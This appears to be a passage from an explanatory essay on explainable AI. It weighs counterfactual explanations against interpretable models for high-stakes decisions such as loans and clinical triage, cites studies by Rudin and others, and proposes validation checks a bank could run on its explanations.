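People had much more room to improve at spotting fake hotel reviews than at judging whether beer reviews were positive. People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Bansal and colleagues list two studies in which people were right 51% and 55% of the time, while the models were right 87% and 86% of the time. Guo and colleagues estimate that people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reader could gain from the hotel reviews. Most people can already tell whether a beer review is positive, and the explanations contained almost no useful information that wasn't already reflected in their decisions.

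However, the random highlights helped almost as much as the real ones, and the intervals overlap. People may have trusted the model more whenever they saw any highlighting, which would have raised their accuracy because the model was much better than they were. Lee and Chew also cite the original study for evidence that random explanations can increase trust. A bank that tested its explanations only on cases where the model is more accurate than its officers could conclude that faithful explanations had helped, when false ones would have done nearly as well.

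Guo and colleagues also considered one kind of counterfactual for chest X-rays, the most similar existing case for which the model had made a different prediction. On its own, this case was more informative about the patient's condition than importance scores were. But it added little to what doctors' decisions already reflected, and those decisions were simulated from written reports, so no doctor had used the counterfactuals.

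### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether loan officers or clinicians decide better when shown counterfactual edits of real letters or notes. The experiments on text used highlights, similar examples or written arguments. Those on counterfactuals used tables, images or video, and only Lee and Chew's measured professionals' decisions, with seven therapists. Recent work on credit has the same gap. For example, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines how laypeople misread explanations, including counterfactuals, of a model that scores applicants from a table of credit data.

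Results from tabular data may not carry over to text, where it is harder to tell what the model reacted to. But an edited letter could also help the loan officer more than a table would, if it exposed a mistake she would never make herself, such as reacting to the word "seasonal".

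## Is a counterfactual explanation enough to rely on a black box when the stakes are high?

If a bank finds that the word "seasonal" affects its model's decisions, it can keep the model and explain each decision in a letter to the applicant, or replace it with a model simple enough for people to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing it whenever a wrong decision could seriously harm someone.

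### The case for readable models

An interpretable model, in Rudin's sense, has a deliberately limited form, such as a short list of if-then rules, so that people can follow how it works. American courts use a secret score called COMPAS, based on more than 130 factors, in parole and bail decisions. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS in data from one Florida county.

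Rudin argues that simpler models need not be less accurate, as many people assume, at least when the data already consist of meaningful features, such as income or number of late payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the contest's data. Rudin suggests that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that such a large set probably includes a simple one.

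Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". A perfectly accurate explanation would be a copy of the model, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which cases are in the 10% where it disagrees.

A black box also makes it hard to take outside information into account. Suppose the van company tells the loan officer that it recorded the hairdresser's missed payment by mistake. A scorecard would show how many points to give back, but a black box would not.

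Rudin doesn't think counterfactuals solve these problems, partly because the easiest change for one applicant may be hard for another, a point Barocas and colleagues later argued in more detail. Rudin mainly proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

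### Does the argument hold for text?

The claim about accuracy is the least certain part of Rudin's argument. Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters more for images and speech, which consist of pixels and sound rather than meaningful features. Letters have the same problem, because someone has to turn their words into features first.

Language models can now do this. In the method from *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no questions and answers them for every text. A simple formula adds up the weighted answers, much like a scorecard. Given the formula's mistakes, Haiku replaces the least useful questions, for up to 15 rounds. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of a formula based on word counts and that of Haiku prompted to classify the texts directly.

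| Task | Word counts | Ten questions | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, four topics | 80.0% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Online comments, seven emotions | 31.3% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The credit data came from the FICO contest, and Butler and colleagues turned its tables into text. Half of the applicants in the test were bad risks, but Haiku, when prompted directly, labelled about 81% of all applicants as bad risks and did no better than chance. The comparison favours the readable model, which learned from 400 labelled cases while the prompted model had none. Haiku is also a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But a bank that prompted Haiku without trying a simpler method would have made worse decisions than if it had used a model based on word counts.

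The readable model was clearly less accurate on news articles. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) avoided this loss with a more complicated model, which scores many concepts and bases its prediction on those scores. Its best version classified 95.1% of news articles correctly, compared with 94.8% for an ordinary classifier. On toxic comments its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was slightly lower than the ordinary classifier's (0.708 against 0.716), and the gap was larger on fine-grained emotions. But the model learns its own concepts, and a language model names them afterwards. Ranjbar and colleagues acknowledge that some may have no clear name, so this model is much harder to read than ten questions.

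Even named concepts can be hard to interpret if their scores are not a plain yes or no. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of asking whether a bird has a grey breast. A person would answer "no" for a blue breast, but a model might give 0.2, which passes on extra information under the label "grey breast". In a loan letter, a score of 0.2 for "missed a payment" might mean only that the applicant sounded apologetic.

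The loss of accuracy can be severe in medicine. In *ShifaMind*, Sved and Lu (2026) trained models to assign 50 diagnosis codes to hospital discharge notes. A model that could use only its scores for 160 named concepts had an average F1 of 0.164, compared with 0.711 for the best existing black box. Their own design reached 0.712, but the concept scores it shows to clinicians come from a separate branch of the model that plays no part in the diagnosis. A clinician could read those scores carefully and still be wrong about what the model used, which is Rudin's objection to explained black boxes. More encouragingly, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that training a model to rely on clinically meaningful concepts improved its predictions of death after intensive care.

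None of these experiments used loan letters, so a bank would have to make the comparison itself. Rudin's weaker proposal seems right for text, because it would require the bank to find out how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model.

A readable model of text usually still contains a black box, because a language model answers its questions about the text. If Haiku wrongly finds a missed payment in a letter, the formula will add the wrong points. But a loan officer can check that answer against the letter in seconds, which she can't do with a bare "reject".

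Readable models don't automatically lead to better decisions either. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time on their own, 81% with a model's verdict, and 83% when they also saw which of six concepts, such as time pressure, the model had detected. The last two figures did not differ significantly. On emails that the model got wrong, seeing the concepts raised people's accuracy from 55% to 68%, a barely significant difference. Some participants could also change the concepts and see the new verdict, which amounts to asking for counterfactuals, but this didn't make them more accurate overall.

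### Why explanations can't replace validation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients, and warns against requiring explanations for clinical models. It recommends rigorous validation instead, which means measuring a model's accuracy both on cases like those it learned from (internal validation) and on cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital (external validation).

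A counterfactual explanation can correctly describe what would change a model's decision, whether that decision is right or wrong. Suppose a triage model sends home everyone under 60 with chest pain. A doctor could truthfully tell a 59-year-old man that he would have had a heart test if he had been a year older. To find out how many heart attacks the model had missed, the hospital would have to check what happened to the patients who were sent home.

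Validation can also miss serious faults. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) found this in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, when they built a model to detect brain injuries in children from emergency notes. An AI agent chose five yes-or-no questions, and doctors and data scientists reviewed them after each round. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random injured child above a random uninjured one.

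The first version of the model had a high score of 0.92, partly because the diagnosis was already in many children's notes. The team discovered this by reading the model and seeing that one of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed. Doctors usually know that only after a scan, so the team investigated and found that many of the children had come from other hospitals with the diagnosis already recorded.

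A later version had sensible questions and an AUC of 0.90, but the AUC was 0.93 at one of the two hospital sites and 0.71 at the other. Loss of consciousness, the most important question, was a much better sign of injury at the first site, which nobody could have learned by reading the questions. Giving the sites equal weight raised the lower AUC to 0.80 without reducing the higher one.

Counterfactual edits might have exposed the first fault in a black box, because deleting "brain bleed" from a note would probably have lowered the predicted risk a lot. But someone would have had to find that phrase among thousands, whereas the readable model listed it as one of five questions.

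### What counterfactuals can still do

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is about simplified copies of a model, which have to match it in every case. A counterfactual concerns only two texts. If the bank runs both letters and the model reliably rejects one and approves the other, the explanation is true of the model, even if it reveals little about how the model treats other letters. A highlighted word or a model's stated reason is harder to check this way.

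A bank can also use counterfactuals to test a model it has bought from another company, because the test requires no access to the model's internals. Counterfactuals also partly solve the problem of outside information. The loan officer could add a sentence to the letter saying that the van company had made a mistake, then run the letter through the model again. This works only if the model responds sensibly to the correction, which the points model from the first section would not.

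The strongest argument for counterfactuals is that they can show when a forbidden factor influences a decision. Suppose changing only an applicant's name from Emma to Fatima turns an approval into a refusal, while changing it from Emma to Alice has no effect. The bank may still not know why the model approves most letters, but it has good reason to suspect discrimination, which an overall accuracy figure would not have revealed. Audits that edit many cases can then show whether the problem is widespread.

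Readable models need such tests too. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that a concept-based model can still react to mentions of identity. They swapped these mentions in comments and measured the change in the model's toxicity score. Adjusting the concept weights nearly halved the average change, from 0.45 to 0.24, while the F1 score fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

Counterfactual explanations are therefore not enough to justify relying on a black box. A single edit can reveal a serious fault in the model, but no number of reasonable-looking explanations can establish that it is accurate or fair.

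### Checks before showing an explanation

If a bank or hospital has validated its model and still wants to give people counterfactual explanations, it should first run each edited text through the same version of the model, with the same prompt and in a new conversation. This catches edits that don't change the model's output as claimed, which language models often suggest when explaining their own outputs.

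If the model's answers vary, the bank should then repeat the runs. Suppose it runs the hairdresser's original letter 30 times and gets 27 rejections, then runs the payment edit 30 times and gets 18. The rejection rate falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a difference of 0.30. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{30} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{30}} \approx 0.105$$

The difference is almost three times its standard error, so the edit very probably has an effect. Its size is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.51. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many runs. CHIVE, which also used 30 runs, would have classed this edit as neither having an effect nor lacking one.

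The model still rejects the edited letter in 60% of runs, so "You would have got the loan with a clean payment record" would be false more often than true, even though the payment record clearly matters. The bank could say that a clean record would have improved her chances. It should also ask why it uses a model that approves the same letter in one run out of ten. If the bank tried 20 edits and kept the one with the biggest drop in rejections, luck probably exaggerated that drop. The bank should then test the chosen edit again with new runs.

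Next, the bank should try other edits of the same concept. It might write the clean payment record in four more ways and add four harmless rewordings of the original letter. If all the payment edits lower the rejection rate and the harmless ones don't, the explanation can refer to her payment record. If only one wording lowers it, the model is probably reacting to particular words, and the bank should send the result to its developers instead of the applicant. With the original letter and the first edit, this makes ten letters and 300 runs, which a program can do.

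An expert should then judge whether the edit describes a possible case and changes only what it should. A loan officer might notice that an edited letter about a new bookkeeping business still asks for money to buy hairdryers, and a doctor might notice an impossible combination of symptoms. It would be better not to tell the expert which edits changed the model's decision, since knowing this could make those edits seem more sensible.

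The last check is to test the explanations with the people who will use them. Bogani and colleagues' experiment is a good model because it compared people working alone, with the model's verdict, and with both the verdict and concepts, and it included cases that the model got wrong. As earlier trials showed, ratings of trust or satisfaction are not enough. For applicants, the bank should test whether they understand what the explanation does and doesn't guarantee. It can do the expert and user checks on a sample of explanations, since checking every letter would be too slow.

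### Who can run the checks?

A bank that runs its own model can do all of this. A bank that rents a model needs a contract that allows enough test runs and keeps the old version available, because an updated model may produce different decisions. A hospital also needs a separate copy of its system for testing. If a doctor deleted "shortness of breath" from a real patient's record to see how the model's output changed, a colleague might act on the altered record.

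Rudin points out that outside researchers may be unable even to submit test cases to a proprietary model. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* distinguishes such deliberate secrecy, which can protect trade secrets or patients' data, from opacity caused by a model's complexity. Counterfactual tests can be used on a model that is too complex to understand, but only if the tester is allowed to run it.

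The hairdresser is in the weakest position. She can test an edit only by applying again, which gives her one decision, while the bank's comparison of two letters took 60 runs. She also can't honestly test the occupation edit, because she would have to claim to be a bookkeeper. Trying both letters on a public chatbot wouldn't help much, since she doesn't know the bank's model or prompt.

The bank both chooses the explanation and checks it. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that developers can manipulate counterfactual explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. An applicant who sees only the explanation could not detect this.

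A regulator or independent auditor could run the checks for her without seeing the model's code. The bank would have to keep the letter, the prompt and the version of the model that made the decision. The auditor would have to choose some of the edits, because otherwise the bank could submit only the payment edit, which would pass, and the auditor would never test a change to her occupation.
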